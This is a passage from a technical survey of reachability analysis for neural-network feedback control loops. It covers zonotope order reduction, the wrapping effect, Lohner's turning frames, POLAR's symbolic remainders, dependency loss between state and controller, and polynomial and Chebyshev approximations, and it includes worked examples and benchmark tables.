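| GENE (genetic model) | 20 | 0.107 | 0.667 | 0.459 | 0.107 |
| JET (jet engine) | 3 | exploded | 0.105 | 0.0276 | 0.159 |
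| JET (jet engine) | 20 | 0.0269 | 0.0252 | 0.0269 | 0.0319 |

All runs of a scenario enclose the same true set, so the smallest width is an upper limit on the true width. For the enzyme model, this limit is 0.0418, so at least 97% of the 1.69 width that Girard's method gave at order 3 is overestimation. Part of that excess is indirect, because a wider set has larger linearisation errors, which widen it further. The effect of a short generator list depends very much on the plant. In the genetic model, the width from Girard's method fell by less than 4% between orders 3 and 20.

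The rotated box failed even though it was tighter than the ordinary box in the random tests by Kopetzki and colleagues. Tightness after one reduction is evidently a poor guide to tightness after many. A likely reason is that ordinary boxes always use the same axes. Generators parallel to an axis barely turn over a short time step, so boxing them again enlarges the set only slightly, whereas the rotated box uses the principal axes, which can change at each reduction.

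RAZeR matched or beat the best of the four established methods in 82% of cases, and its computing time was on average only 10% longer. It did worse on the jet engine, where its set at order 3 was almost six times as wide as the one from absorption alone, and on the ROBE scenario, where its width at order 3 was 0.0188 against 0.0025 for Combastel's method. Krsmanović and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate predictions of the next map. In support of this explanation, a simpler version that makes no prediction, and absorbs a generator whenever the immediate penalty is below a tenth of the generator's size, gave a width of 0.00116 on ROBE. It also gave 0.32 instead of 1.35 on the enzyme model at order 3, so predicting the next map does not always help.

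The scenarios come from benchmarks for nonlinear plants rather than neural feedback loops. Their surplus generators come mainly from linearisation errors, whereas in a neural loop the network may add a hundred or more at every step. The experiments show that reduction alone can make a set explode, but they don't measure how often this happens in neural loops.

### Discarding unlikely states

Given a probability distribution for the disturbance, a tool can also shorten the list of generators by dropping parts of the set that the state will almost never reach. Kousik (2026), in *Zonotents*, attaches a probability density to a zonotope and calls the pair a zonotent. An outer reduction of a zonotent still encloses the whole set. An inner reduction stays inside the set and aims to discard no more than a chosen share of the probability. A free reduction has the same kind of limit but may both omit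 reachable states and include unreachable ones.

One experiment measures the effect of ordinary order reduction alone, using a two-state linear system with no neural network or linearisation. Each step rotates the state by 20 degrees, shrinks it by 15% and adds a bounded disturbance. After five steps the exact zonotope has 17 generators and an area of 2.56. Reducing it to four generators after every step raised the area by 80%, to 4.61. An inner reduction with a budget of 0.1% per step lowered the area to 0.52, although it missed that budget at one of the five steps.

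A second experiment uses the same dynamics, with a smaller disturbance, for the tracking error of a robot 0.4 m wide that drives between two obstacles. Kousik determined the narrowest gap that each kind of set could prove passable:

| Set | Narrowest gap | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Exact zonotope | 0.97 m | no collision |
| Outer reduction to four generators | 1.49 m | no collision |
| Inner and free reductions | 0.56 to 0.60 m | collision probability at most 1.2% |

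These guarantees apply only at the time steps. At those steps, a gap of 1.2 m is safe even in the worst case, which can be proved with the exact zonotope but not with the reduced one. The gaps in the last row are much smaller mostly because a small risk is accepted. Confidence ellipses with the same risk bound certified a gap of 0.55 m without any order reduction.

These probabilistic reductions don't replace the worst-case analysis, because they need a distribution, which the set W does not provide, and a state outside the reduced set may still be reachable. In the first experiment, the inner reduction met its budget at only one of the five steps when the disturbance was uniformly distributed. The method also covers only linear systems so far.

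*Underapproximative Methods for the Order Reduction of Zonotopes* (Lützow, Kochdumper and Althoff, 2025) develops inner reductions that do not use probabilities. The reduced zonotope stays inside the original. Reducing an inner approximation this way therefore gives another inner approximation, which can help to prove that a loop is unsafe but not that it is safe.

### When binary variables accumulate

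Hybrid zonotopes avoid the network's error bands. A hybrid zonotope has ordinary generators, whose coefficients can take any value between −1 and 1, and binary generators, whose coefficients must be exactly −1 or 1. The coefficients must also satisfy a set of linear equations. One binary coefficient can select whether a ReLU neuron is on or off, so the set describes both branches exactly and can consist of many separate convex pieces.

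Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, count four added ordinary generators, one binary generator and three equations for each neuron whose input range straddles zero. For the loop with 128 neurons and 50 steps, that would be up to 25,600 ordinary generators, 6,400 binary generators and 19,200 equations from the network alone. The disturbance adds no binary generators directly, but it widens the set, which can make more neurons' input ranges straddle zero.

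None of this adds overapproximation error, but it makes it harder to check whether the set touches an unsafe region. The tool does this check by solving a mixed-integer program. In the worst case, the solver has to consider every combination of the binary coefficients, and each new coefficient doubles the number of combinations.

Zhang and Xu cap the number of binary generators. They rank the undecided neurons by the area of the triangle that encloses both branches of the ReLU, which is −lr/2 for an input range from l to r. The neurons with the largest triangles keep their exact description, up to the cap, and the triangle replaces it for the others. Raising the cap never makes the set larger, and the set is exact once the cap covers all undecided neurons.

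The cap limits the hardest part of the solver's computation, but the list of generators still grows, because replacing an exact neuron with a triangle turns its binary generator into an ordinary one and keeps all three equations. A long horizon would still need some form of order reduction.

The demonstration uses a small system of two carts connected by springs. Recurrent networks, which have a memory of earlier inputs, represent both the plant and the controller. The total number of undecided neurons rose from three at step 2 to nine at step 5, so the exact set had at most 2⁹ = 512 combinations to check. At 50 steps with thousands of undecided neurons, an exact check could be infeasible, and the method would have to replace most of the neurons with triangles to stay under the cap.

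## Enclosing the set again at every step

Order reduction puts some of a zonotope's generators into a box. Some tools box the whole set after every step, because a box needs only two numbers per state variable and makes the next step faster to compute. Everett and colleagues give a closed-form formula for the next set's bounds when the current set is a box. For five steps of a double integrator, the formula took 0.017 seconds, while a linear-programming solver, which also accepts other polytopes, took 0.229 seconds to find the same bounds.

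Enclosing the set in a new box at every step can make the computed set grow even when the loop only turns the true set. This growth is called the wrapping effect. For example, if a loop turns an upright square of width 1 by 45 degrees at each step, the square stands on one corner after the first step, and the smallest upright box around it is √2 wide. The tool starts the next step from this whole box, including four corners that no state can reach, so the next box is 2 wide. After 20 steps the computed width is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, while the true set is still a square of width 1.

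### Moore's rotating box

The wrapping effect comes from interval analysis, which computes with ranges instead of single numbers. Ramon Moore, the field's founder, identified the effect, and according to *A Novel Approach to the Initial Value Problem* (2025), experts have considered reducing it essential ever since. Moore's classic example is the pair of equations x' = y, y' = −x, whose solutions circle the origin. In *Covers for Initial Value Problem*, Zhang and Yap (2026) start with a box of width 0.1 and enclose the set in a new box after every eighth of a turn. After one revolution, the box is 1.6 wide, although the true set has returned to the original square.

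A turn by θ multiplies the width by |cos θ| + |sin θ|. For quarter turns this factor is 1, so four of them cause no growth. Eight turns of 45 degrees multiply the width by 16, and 360 turns of one degree multiply it by about 480. As the steps get smaller, the growth per revolution approaches e^(2π), or about 535. Shortening the time step to reduce the approximation error can therefore make the wrapping worse.

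### Why boxes can diverge in a stable loop

Consider again the linear loop x(k+1) = Mx(k) + w(k). Let r(k) list the half-widths of the box at step k, and let w̄ list the disturbance bounds, one for each coordinate. Coordinate i of Mx is the sum of the terms Mᵢⱼxⱼ. Inside a box, every xⱼ can take its worst value regardless of the others, so the sum can deviate from its centre by |Mᵢ₁|r₁ + |Mᵢ₂|r₂ + … . Adding the disturbance gives

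r(k+1) = |M| r(k) + w̄,

where |M| is M with every entry replaced by its absolute value. From a known starting state, repeated boxing therefore gives

r(k) = (I + |M| + |M|² + … + |M|ᵏ⁻¹) w̄.

The true half-widths, from the exact sum for linear loops, are

(I + |M| + |M²| + … + |Mᵏ⁻¹|) w̄.

The only difference is that the absolute value comes before the multiplication in |M|², so positive and negative products can't cancel as they can in M².

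The spectral radius of a matrix is the largest magnitude among its eigenvalues. A stable loop has a matrix M with spectral radius below 1, but the boxes settle only if |M| also has a spectral radius below 1. If the spectral radius of |M| is above 1, the boxes grow exponentially. If it is exactly 1 and every coordinate has some disturbance, the boxes grow without limit, because a weighted sum of their half-widths rises by the same amount at each step.

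For example, let M turn the state by 45 degrees and shrink it by a factor of 0.8. Its spectral radius is 0.8. Every entry of |M| is 0.8/√2, or about 0.566, and the spectral radius of |M| is 1.131. With a known starting state and a disturbance of at most 0.01 in each coordinate, the half-widths are:

| Step | True set | Boxed at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 5 | 0.039 | 0.065 |
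| 10 | 0.053 | 0.185 |
| 20 | 0.059 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.059 | 36.4 |
| 100 | 0.059 | 17,500 |

This false growth is exactly proportional to the disturbance bound. With a bound of 0.02, the box reaches 72.8 after 50 steps, and with no disturbance it remains a single point. A user who compared runs with and without the disturbance would attribute the whole 36.4 to it, although the disturbance can move the state by only 0.059. A plot of width against the disturbance bound wouldn't reveal the problem, because both sets give a straight line through zero.

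*Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (Revol, 2022) gives the example of a signal-processing filter whose output is 1.8 times the previous output minus 0.9 times the one before, plus an input known to within half a percent. M has spectral radius 0.949, and |M| has spectral radius 2.208. In simulation the output settles around 14, but the width of the interval is 117 after ten steps and about 10³³ after a hundred. For the same filter, the exact sum gives a long-run width of at most 0.6.

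Boxes that converge can also be far too wide. If the rotation scales the state by 0.7 instead of 0.8, the spectral radius of |M| is 0.99 and the boxes' half-width converges to 0.995, while the true reachable set's half-width converges to 0.039.

### Minus signs and coordinates

If M has no negative entries, then |M| = M and boxing gives the exact range of every coordinate, provided the initial set is a box or a point. The double integrator without a controller has such an M.

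With the stabilising feedback u = −0.04p − 0.4v, the rows of M become (1, 1) and (−0.04, 0.6). Both eigenvalues of M are 0.8, but |M| has spectral radius 1.083. With a disturbance bound of 0.01, the boxed position spread is 11.2 after 50 steps and 610 after 100, while the true spread never exceeds 0.25. Without any controller, the spread after 100 steps would be 49.5. Boxing thus makes a working controller look much worse than no controller, because |M| replaces −0.04 with 0.04, so the position correction adds to the spread instead of reducing it.

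The earlier change of coordinates to p and q = v + 0.2p removes the minus sign from the matrix, so boxing gives the exact limits for both coordinates.

No such fixed change of coordinates works for the rotation, because replacing the entries of any 2 × 2 matrix with the same eigenvalues by their absolute values gives a matrix with a spectral radius of at least 1.131. The coordinate frame has to turn with the set instead.

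### Lohner's turning frames

Rudolf Lohner's method stores the set as a box in a movable coordinate frame. *High-order Lohner-type algorithm for rigorous computation of Poincaré maps* (2022) writes the set as x₀ + Cr + E, where x₀ is the centre, C is the frame, r is the box and E holds the local errors. According to *Algorithm for rigorous integration of Delay Differential Equations* (2016), Lohner's original idea was to keep the spread of the initial set separate from the errors that each step adds.

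For a linear loop, one step of the usual version works as follows:

1. Multiply the current frame by M.
2. Split the product into a matrix Q with perpendicular columns and an upper triangular matrix R. This is a QR factorisation.
3. Use Q as the new frame. The old box contributes |R| times its half-widths.
4. Enclose the new disturbance in the turned frame and add it.

In the rotation example, R is 0.8 times the identity matrix, so the old box shrinks without any false growth. The remaining error comes from the fourth step, because W is an upright square and the frame is at 45 degrees to it at every odd step. The half-width is exact at even steps. At odd steps it approaches 0.087 instead of 0.059, which is 47% too wide, but this excess doesn't build up.

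Zhang and Yap tested the benefit of Lohner's frames on Moore's rotation by covering the final set with small boxes that had to stay within 0.02 of it. When their algorithm enclosed the set in a box at each internal step, the number of covering boxes grew with the final time. With Lohner's frames, it needed 85 covering boxes at each of the nine final times they checked.

For a general matrix, the result depends on how close its eigenvectors are to perpendicular. Their condition number measures this and is 1 when they are perpendicular. Revol compares the known bounds on the width after n steps and finds that the condition number is raised to the power n for a fixed perpendicular frame, while the corresponding term for Lohner's method contains it only once.

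Revol's experiments are less encouraging than this comparison suggests. The test matrices were stable, but their absolute values had a spectral radius above 1. In ten dimensions, Lohner's method and the fixed frames all diverged rapidly after 30 or 40 steps. Affine arithmetic, which gives each uncertainty its own symbol much as a zonotope gives it a generator, stayed bounded but took about 8 seconds instead of 0.02. In a hundred dimensions, it also eventually diverged. These tests may underestimate Lohner's method, because Revol used a basic QR factorisation without the column reordering that Lohner recommends.

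Boxing the set only every k-th step kept the enclosure bounded in all of these tests, with k large enough to bring the spectral radius of |Mᵏ| below 1. In the rotation example, k = 2 is enough because two steps make a quarter turn, which maps upright boxes to upright boxes. The half-width then converges to the correct 0.059. Revol considers this method ad hoc because it relies on the matrix staying the same.

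A box can't fit a curved set, even in a perfect frame. In an example that Zhang and Yap take from Eijgenraam, the starting points lie on a line segment, and the exact flow bends it into a parabola. When the starting interval runs from −1 to 1 and the flow lasts one time unit, any convex set around the parabola contains a point 0.618 away from it. Boxes, zonotopes and ellipsoids are all convex, so none of them can avoid this error. Zhang and Yap instead used a union of boxes, but they needed 213 to stay within 0.3 of the parabola and 46,421 to stay within 0.02.

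### More facets

Another option is to use more directions for the enclosure while keeping them fixed. In 2021, Everett and colleagues compared boxes with polygons of 8 and 35 sides on a double integrator with a small neural controller and no noise. More sides gave tighter sets, and computing time rose in proportion to the number of sides.

Simple geometry explains the improvement. Suppose a tool always uses a regular polygon with m sides in the same orientation. The worst possible turn then multiplies its width by 1/cos(π/m):

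| Sides | Worst growth per step | After 50 such steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.414 | 34 million-fold |
| 8 | 1.082 | 52-fold |
| 35 | 1.004 | 1.22-fold |

When the rotation example turns by exactly 45 degrees, eight sides are enough to represent the true set without error, because the set and every disturbance term have sides only in the same eight directions.

The number of facets becomes a problem in higher dimensions. A box for a 12-state quadrotor has 24 facets. Adding one for each diagonal direction between two axes brings the total to 288, which would take about twelve times as long if computation time grew in proportion to the number of facets. Everett and colleagues note that choosing the directions well could also improve the bounds, but that requires knowing how the set will turn.

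### Adding up disturbances without enclosing them again

For a fixed matrix M, a tool can avoid wrapping and still store the disturbance part as a box. Girard, Le Guernic and Maler used the fact that D(k+1) is D(k) plus MᵏW. Their method keeps MᵏW exactly, adds its bounding box to a running total, and then multiplies MᵏW by M for the next step. The running total is never multiplied by M, so later steps can't amplify the error from each boxing.

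In the rotation example, this gives the exact range of both coordinates at every step. The only remaining error comes from using a box instead of the true octagon, which makes the limiting set's area 16% too large. This error matters only if the safety rule involves a combination of the coordinates.

The method requires the same matrix M at every step. If M changes, the new matrix has to be applied to all the earlier disturbances, and the old total can't be reused to compute the next one. In a neural feedback loop M usually changes, because the linear approximation of the network depends on the current set. The tool therefore has to store the disturbance terms separately and map each of them at every step. A zonotope keeps them as separate generators until order reduction replaces some of them with a box. RAZeR limits the resulting over-approximation by estimating the next map before the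 reduction.

### Symbolic remainders in POLAR

Taylor models avoid some wrapping because their polynomial part keeps the dependence on the initial state. But as Wang and colleagues point out, the remainder, which bounds the error, is still a box. A neural network applies one linear map after another to this remainder. If one layer rotated it by 45 degrees and the next rotated it back, enclosing the result in a new box after each layer would double its width, even though the two rotations cancel.

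Huang, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *POLAR*, adapted a remedy from earlier work on differential equations. Let Φᵢ be the linear part of layer i, made up of its weights and the slopes of its neuron functions, and let Jᵢ be the new error box from that layer. The tool stores the accumulated error as

Jᵢ + ΦᵢJᵢ₋₁ + ΦᵢΦᵢ₋₁Jᵢ₋₂ + …

and multiplies the matrices together before it computes any widths. This has the same form as the disturbance sum, with layers in place of time steps. These stored terms are called symbolic remainders. The number of matrix operations grows with the square of the number of layers, instead of in proportion to it, because every new layer updates all the stored products.

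Huang and colleagues measured the effect on a quadrotor with 12 states, a sigmoid controller with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, and 50 control steps. There was no disturbance, so the remainder consists entirely of approximation and enclosure error. These are its widths for one state at step 50:

| Initial radius | Polynomial order | Ordinary remainders | Symbolic remainders |
|---|---|---|---|
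| 0.05 | 2 | 0.00075 | 0.00013 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.00052 | 0.000065 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 0.00049 | 0.000062 |
| 0.1 | 2 | failed | 0.0023 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.0016 | 0.00019 |
| 0.2 | 2 | failed | failed |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.0050 | 0.00092 |
| 0.4 | 4 | failed | failed |

Symbolic remainders made the error about five to eight times smaller wherever both versions finished. At radius 0.05, raising the polynomial order from 3 to 4 reduced the error by only about 6%. Most of the error in the ordinary version therefore came from how the tool carried the remainders through the network, not from the polynomial order. Despite the extra bookkeeping, symbolic remainders could also shorten the run. At radius 0.2 and order 3, it took 412 seconds instead of 721, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the smaller sets the tool has to explore.

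The failures at larger radii show that wrapping inside the network is only part of the problem. At radius 0.4, the tool completed the 50 steps only at order 4 with both symbolic remainders and a second kind of polynomial for the neurons.

POLAR and POLAR-Express both enclose the accumulated error in a box again at the network's output. When there are several control inputs, like the quadrotor's three, this loses the relation between their errors at every control step. It loses nothing when there is only one input, because the error there is just an interval.

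### Shapes that follow the trajectory

Lohner's frames turn, but their axes stay perpendicular. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2025), in *Efficient Norm-Based Reachable Sets via Iterative Dynamic Programming*, use a shape that can also stretch and shear continuously. Their sets, called normotopes, contain all states x with

‖α(x − c)‖ ≤ y.

Here c is the centre, the matrix α determines the shape, and the number y determines the size. The set is an ellipsoid or a polytope, depending on the norm. Earlier methods of this kind kept α fixed over a stretch of time, then enclosed the old shape in a new one. Changing α continuously avoids this repeated enclosure.

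For a linear system x' = Ax without disturbances, changing α at the rate −αA reproduces the true set exactly, and y stays constant. For nonlinear systems, y has to grow to cover the error, and the method searches for changes of α that make the final set small. On a robot arm, the first computed sets became too large before the end of the ten-second horizon, but after five rounds of optimisation they stayed small enough for the full horizon. Twenty rounds took 7.5 seconds. On a Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear test system, optimisation made the early sets larger but the final set smaller.

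Neither example has a disturbance or a neural controller. Harapanahalli and Coogan prove a version with disturbances, in which y also grows at a rate equal to the largest disturbance as measured by α. By their formula, the ideal shape for an undisturbed system can be very bad for a disturbed one.

Suppose two independent states start from known values and decay at rates 2 and 1, each with a disturbance of at most 0.01. Without disturbances, the ideal shape shrinks faster along the first state than along the second, so it becomes narrow in that direction. Each new disturbance is large relative to that width, so y grows quickly. Because y sets the size of the normotope in every direction, the computed half-width of the second state reaches 0.74 after five seconds and 110 after ten, while the true value stays below 0.01. A fixed square would give the correct range for the second state and a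 range for the first that is at most twice as wide as the true one.

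## Bounding the network and losing its link to the state

Error from the controller remains even when the set shape turns and stretches with the loop. At every control step, a tool has to replace the network with simpler bounds and then combine those bounds with the plant. If it does either badly, the computed sets may not show that the controller works.

### One neuron over a range of inputs

If the input z of a ReLU neuron, max(z, 0), doesn't change sign within the set, one straight line describes the neuron exactly. If z ranges from a negative l to a positive r, the tool needs two lines to bound the output from above and below. The tightest upper line joins (l, 0) and (r, r). The lower line can be any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1.

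On the range [−a, a], the upper line is 0.5z + 0.5a. At z = 0 the neuron outputs 0, but the line is at 0.5a, so the gap grows in proportion to a. If the lower line also has slope 0.5, the neuron's output lies in a band of half-width a/4.

A tanh neuron has no switching point, but the tool can enclose it in a band parallel to the line between its end points:

| a | ReLU error | tanh error |
|---|---|---|
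| 0.5 | ±0.125 | ±0.014 |
| 1 | ±0.25 | ±0.082 |
| 2 | ±0.5 | ±0.28 |

Between a = 0.5 and a = 1, the tanh error grows almost sixfold, because the curve is nearly straight around zero and then bends. The error levels off for very wide ranges, since tanh stays between −1 and 1.

Most ReLU neurons switch away from the centre of the set. A neuron max(x + b, 0), with x in [−a, a], needs no error band while a is below |b|. Beyond that, the band's half-width is (a² − b²)/(4a). For b = 1, it is zero at a = 1, 0.21 at a = 1.5 and 0.375 at a = 2. If a layer's switching points are spread evenly around the centre, doubling a doubles both the number of neurons that switch inside the set and their average error, so the total error quadruples. This growth continues until every neuron switches inside the set.

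A disturbance therefore widens the set of states immediately, and the wider set loosens the bounds on the controller at the next step. Sensor noise loosens those bounds in the same step, because Everett and colleagues widen the network's input range by the noise bound before relaxing the network.

### From neurons to a whole network

The simplest way through a network is to compute a range for every neuron, layer by layer. CROWN, a 2018 method that many later tools use, carries lines instead of ranges. It starts at the output and works back through the layers, replacing each neuron with one of its two lines. For an upper bound on the output, it uses a neuron's upper line where the weight is positive and its lower line where the weight is negative. The result is a pair of linear functions of the network's input y:

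Φy + β ≤ π(y) ≤ Ψy + α.

CROWN first computes the input range of every neuron by running the same procedure on the earlier layers. A loose bound in an early layer can therefore leave more neurons undecided in later layers. For m layers of n neurons each, the computing time grows as m²n³.

A network with two neurons shows how an error can arise from nothing. Let

u = −0.5 max(x, 0) + 0.5 max(−x, 0).

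This is exactly −0.5x. Over [−a, a] both neurons are undecided, and with parallel lines the method gives

−0.5x − 0.25a ≤ u ≤ −0.5x + 0.25a.

The whole error is an artifact of relaxing the two neurons one at a time, which ignores that one is off whenever the other is on.

### When a stabilising controller looks destabilising

Connect this controller to the plant x' = x + u, with x in [−1, 1]. The next state is 0.5x, so the true range is [−0.5, 0.5]. Suppose a tool records only that u lies between −0.5 and 0.5 and then adds the two ranges. It gets [−1.5, 1.5], as if the controller might push to the right when the state is already at the right-hand edge. This is dependency loss, and it compounds:

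| Step | True half-width | State and input treated separately |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 57.7 |

Without the controller, the half-width would stay at 1. A stronger controller makes the false result worse. With u = −0.9x, the true set shrinks to a tenth of its width at each step, but bounding x and u separately multiplies the width by 1.9.

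If the loop starts from a known state and the disturbance is at most 0.01, the true spread approaches 0.02, but bounding the network separately from the state gives a spread of 1.13 after ten steps. Without the disturbance, both spreads would stay at zero.

Linear bounds like CROWN's allow a tool to keep the link. It substitutes the bounds for u into the plant first and computes the range afterwards. With the parallel lines above, x + u is at most 0.5x + 0.25a, so the half-width shrinks to 0.75a. How well this works depends on the slope of the neurons' lower lines:

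| Slope of lower lines | Bound on u alone | Bound on x + u | Half-width after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.5a (exact) | ±a | 1 |
| 0.5 | ±0.75a | ±0.75a | 0.056 |
| 1 | ±a | ±0.5a (exact) | 0.00098 |

The slope that gives the tightest range for the network alone is the worst choice for the loop. Order reduction had the same problem, because the tightest zonotope at one step could lead to a wider one at the next. A tool that optimises these slopes should therefore optimise them for the next state rather than the control input.

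### The double-integrator experiment of 2021

Everett and colleagues measured how much the link matters on a double integrator with a small ReLU network, which had two hidden layers of five neurons. The loop had no noise and ran for five steps. They divided the area of each computed set by the area of the smallest box around simulated states, then subtracted one to get the error:

| Method | Network and plant | Error | Time |
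|---|---|---|---|
| CL-CROWN | separate | 654,556 | 0.023 s |
| CL-SG-IBP | separate | 70,218 | 0.89 s |
| Reach-LP | together | 1,590 | 0.017 s |
| Reach-SDP | together | 207 | 43 s |
| Reach-LP, initial set split into 16 | together | 34 | 0.26 s |
| Reach-SDP, initial set split into 16 | together | 12 | 670 s |

The clearest comparison is between CL-CROWN and Reach-LP, because both bound the network with CROWN. CL-CROWN keeps only the range of the control input u. For each side of the next set, Reach-LP picks the linear bound on u that moves the next state furthest towards that side, substitutes it into the plant and maximises over the current states. Reach-LP's error was about 400 times smaller than CL-CROWN's, and it took no longer to run. Reach-SDP solves a semidefinite program, a kind of optimisation problem that takes more computation but captures more of the network's behaviour.

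The errors look more dramatic than the sets because each error is divided by an area that shrinks as the controller drives the states together. An error of 1,590 corresponds to a box about 40 times too wide in each direction, and 654,556 to one about 800 times too wide. The errors also vary between versions of the experiment. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021) reported an error of 848 for Reach-LP on the same plant, with a network of the same size. Reach-LP's bounds were still too loose to prove that the loop reached a goal region within 0.25 of the origin in each coordinate, but Reach-SDP proved this with an error of 206.

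The two largest errors come from early tools. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) compared newer methods on the double integrator, again over five steps but with a slightly larger network. All of them split the set of states into parts. The paper's own tool, ReachMM, computed a set with an area of 0.062 in 0.1 seconds and one of 0.0099 in 1.8 seconds. Reach-LP needed 3.1 seconds and 16 parts to get an area of 0.010, and a branch-and-bound method called ReachLipBnB got 0.012 in 3.7 seconds.

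These figures are areas, not error ratios, so they can't be compared with the figures from 2021. The smallest, 0.0099, is an upper limit on the true area, so the area of 0.15 that Reach-LP computed with only four parts is at least fifteen times the true area. The three best results agree closely, which suggests but doesn't prove that they overestimate the true area only slightly.

### Interaction-aware interval bounds

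ReachMM encloses the states in boxes, and Jafarpour and colleagues designed it to keep the link between state and input for nonlinear plants too. They explain the idea with a linear example in continuous time, where ẋ₁ = −2x₁ + x₂, ẋ₂ = x₁ − 2x₂ + u, and the controller is u = −3x₁ − 3x₂. The plant is stable on its own, and the controller makes it settle faster. The task is to find a box with half-widths h₁ and h₂ that the state can never leave.

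If the tool allows every value of u at every state, no such box exists. At the middle of the top edge, where x₁ = 0 and x₂ = h₂, the controller outputs −3h₂, but the tool must also allow u = 3h₂, the output at the middle of the bottom edge. The rate of change of x₂ is then −2h₂ + 3h₂ = h₂, which is positive, so the state leaves the box.

A better method computes the range of u on each edge separately. On the top edge, the rate of change of x₂ is

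x₁ − 2h₂ − 3x₁ − 3h₂.

The method still treats the x₁ from the plant and the −3x₁ from the controller as independent, so together they contribute up to 4h₁. The state can't leave through this edge if 4h₁ ≤ 5h₂. Combining the two terms first gives −2x₁, which contributes at most 2h₁, so the condition becomes 2h₁ ≤ 5h₂. The ratio h₁/h₂ can then be as large as 2.5 instead of 1.25. In both cases the other edges require the ratio to be at least 0.5.

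The edge-by-edge method adds the absolute values of the plant's and the controller's matrix entries, while the interaction-aware method adds the entries first and then takes absolute values. For linear plants, Jafarpour and colleagues prove that the interaction-aware method never gives a larger box than the edge-by-edge method. The interaction-aware method also coincides with the closed-form version of Reach-LP.

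A nonlinear plant has no fixed matrix, so the method bounds the plant's partial derivatives over the current set. Those bounds loosen as the set widens. On a four-state vehicle model with a controller of two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the basic interaction-aware method was more accurate than the edge-by-edge method at first but lost accuracy over longer horizons. Intersecting the boxes from the two methods worked better than using either alone. Another version, which bounds the derivatives for one variable at a time, improved accuracy considerably with little extra computation.

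Sample-and-hold control also weakens the network's link to the state, because the input depends on the state at the last sample and the state has changed since then. The interaction-aware method needs an extra error term to cover this change. For the cruise-control and spacecraft-docking benchmarks, Jafarpour and colleagues used the edge-by-edge method instead.

### Combining Taylor models with linear bounds

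A box method can use the link between the network's output and the state within a step, but afterwards it stores only ranges. Taylor models also keep the link to the initial state from step to step. POLAR propagates their polynomials through the network, while other tools bound the network with linear bounds or zonotopes and use Taylor models for the plant. Xie and Alanwar cite work by Schilling and others that combines Taylor models with zonotopes.

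In the small example, such a combination preserves the link between the control input and the state. If the initial state is x = s, with s in [−1, 1], the parallel linear bounds give u = −0.5s with an error of at most 0.25, so the next state is 0.5s with the same error. The terms in s cancel as they should, both here and at every later step.

The error of ±0.25 needs the same treatment. At the next step it appears in x, and half of it appears in u with the opposite sign. If the tool gave this error its own symbol, the two parts would partly cancel and the total half-width would again shrink to 75%. If the tool stores the error as a plain interval, it adds the two parts, so each step multiplies the old error by 1.5 and then adds a new relaxation error proportional to the width. After ten steps the error interval reaches ±54, close to the ±57.7 that results from ignoring the link altogether.

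A disturbance placed in the error interval would also lose its link to the state, even if the controller were exactly linear. A zonotope avoids this because it gives each disturbance its own generator, and the linear part of the controller acts on that generator just as it acts on the initial state.

### Polynomial zonotopes

Straight lines are a poor fit for a bent neuron function, and polynomial zonotopes allow curves. They consist of all points

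c + Σᵢ (Πₗ αₗ^Eₗᵢ) gᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼhⱼ,

where the factors αₗ and βⱼ run from −1 to 1 and the exponents Eₗᵢ are whole numbers. The terms with βⱼ form an ordinary zonotope. The other terms can share factors, and this sharing records how quantities depend on each other. With a single factor α, for example, the points (α, α²) form a piece of a parabola.

On [−a, a], the parabola 0.5z + z²/(2a) + a/16 approximates a ReLU neuron to within a/16, a quarter of the linear band's error. In the two-neuron controller, the squared terms cancel because both neurons depend on the same factor, leaving −0.5x with an error of at most a/16. The computed set then shrinks to 56% of its width at each step, close to the true 50%. After ten steps its half-width is 0.0032, compared with 0.056 for the linear band.

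The tool would have lost that cancellation if it had replaced each squared term with its range. But when it keeps the polynomials, every layer substitutes polynomials into other polynomials, so the tool has to discard terms above some degree and enclose them in an error set.

### Chebyshev polynomials for smooth controllers

Which polynomial to use for each neuron turns out to matter for sigmoid and tanh networks. Most tools use a Taylor expansion, which is very accurate near the centre of the range. Xie and Alanwar instead use Chebyshev polynomials, which they fit to the whole range. The largest errors for the sigmoid on [−4, 4] were:

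| Degree | Taylor | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.00000000006 |

Raising the degree makes the Taylor error worse because the range extends to 4, beyond where the series converges. A Taylor series of the sigmoid around zero converges only up to a distance of π, where the function becomes infinite in the complex plane. For tanh the distance is π/2, and for a steeper function it is shorter still. It is smallest when the set is centred on the switching point, where the controller's output changes fastest. Chebyshev polynomials have no such limit, although wider ranges require a higher degree.

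Xie and Alanwar built two versions of a tool that differed only in this choice. They tested both on TORA, the cart on a spring, with a sigmoid controller and ten control steps. At the benchmark's published initial set, the two versions agreed to eight digits, so the choice made no difference. Then they enlarged the initial box:

- Up to about 46 times the published width, both computed sets followed the true one.
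- At 75.5 times, the Taylor set was 3.6 times as wide as the Chebyshev set.
- From 82 times on, the Taylor version returned UNKNOWN. Doubling its degree from 4 to 8 didn't help.
- At 100 times, the largest box in the test, the Chebyshev version of degree 4 still completed all ten steps.

The advantage was smaller over longer runs. With a box 52 times the published width, the Chebyshev version lasted 40 control steps and the Taylor version 32. At 40 times the published width, both lasted more than 640 steps.

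The gains on the other loops were also modest. The largest initial set that the Chebyshev version could handle was 5% wider for a cruise controller with a tanh network, and between 7% and 22% wider for three groups of smooth systems without neural networks. On two of those systems, the change turned the safety result from UNKNOWN to PROVEN. The first round of experiments showed larger gains, which shrank once Xie and Alanwar improved the Taylor version's error bounds.

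The method offers no benefit for ReLU controllers. It tied with the Taylor version on a closed-loop benchmark and did slightly worse on single ReLU layers. None of the tests included a disturbance, so the effect of the better polynomials on disturbed loops is unknown. The better polynomials would presumably help most when the disturbance makes the set wide enough for the Taylor error to dominate.

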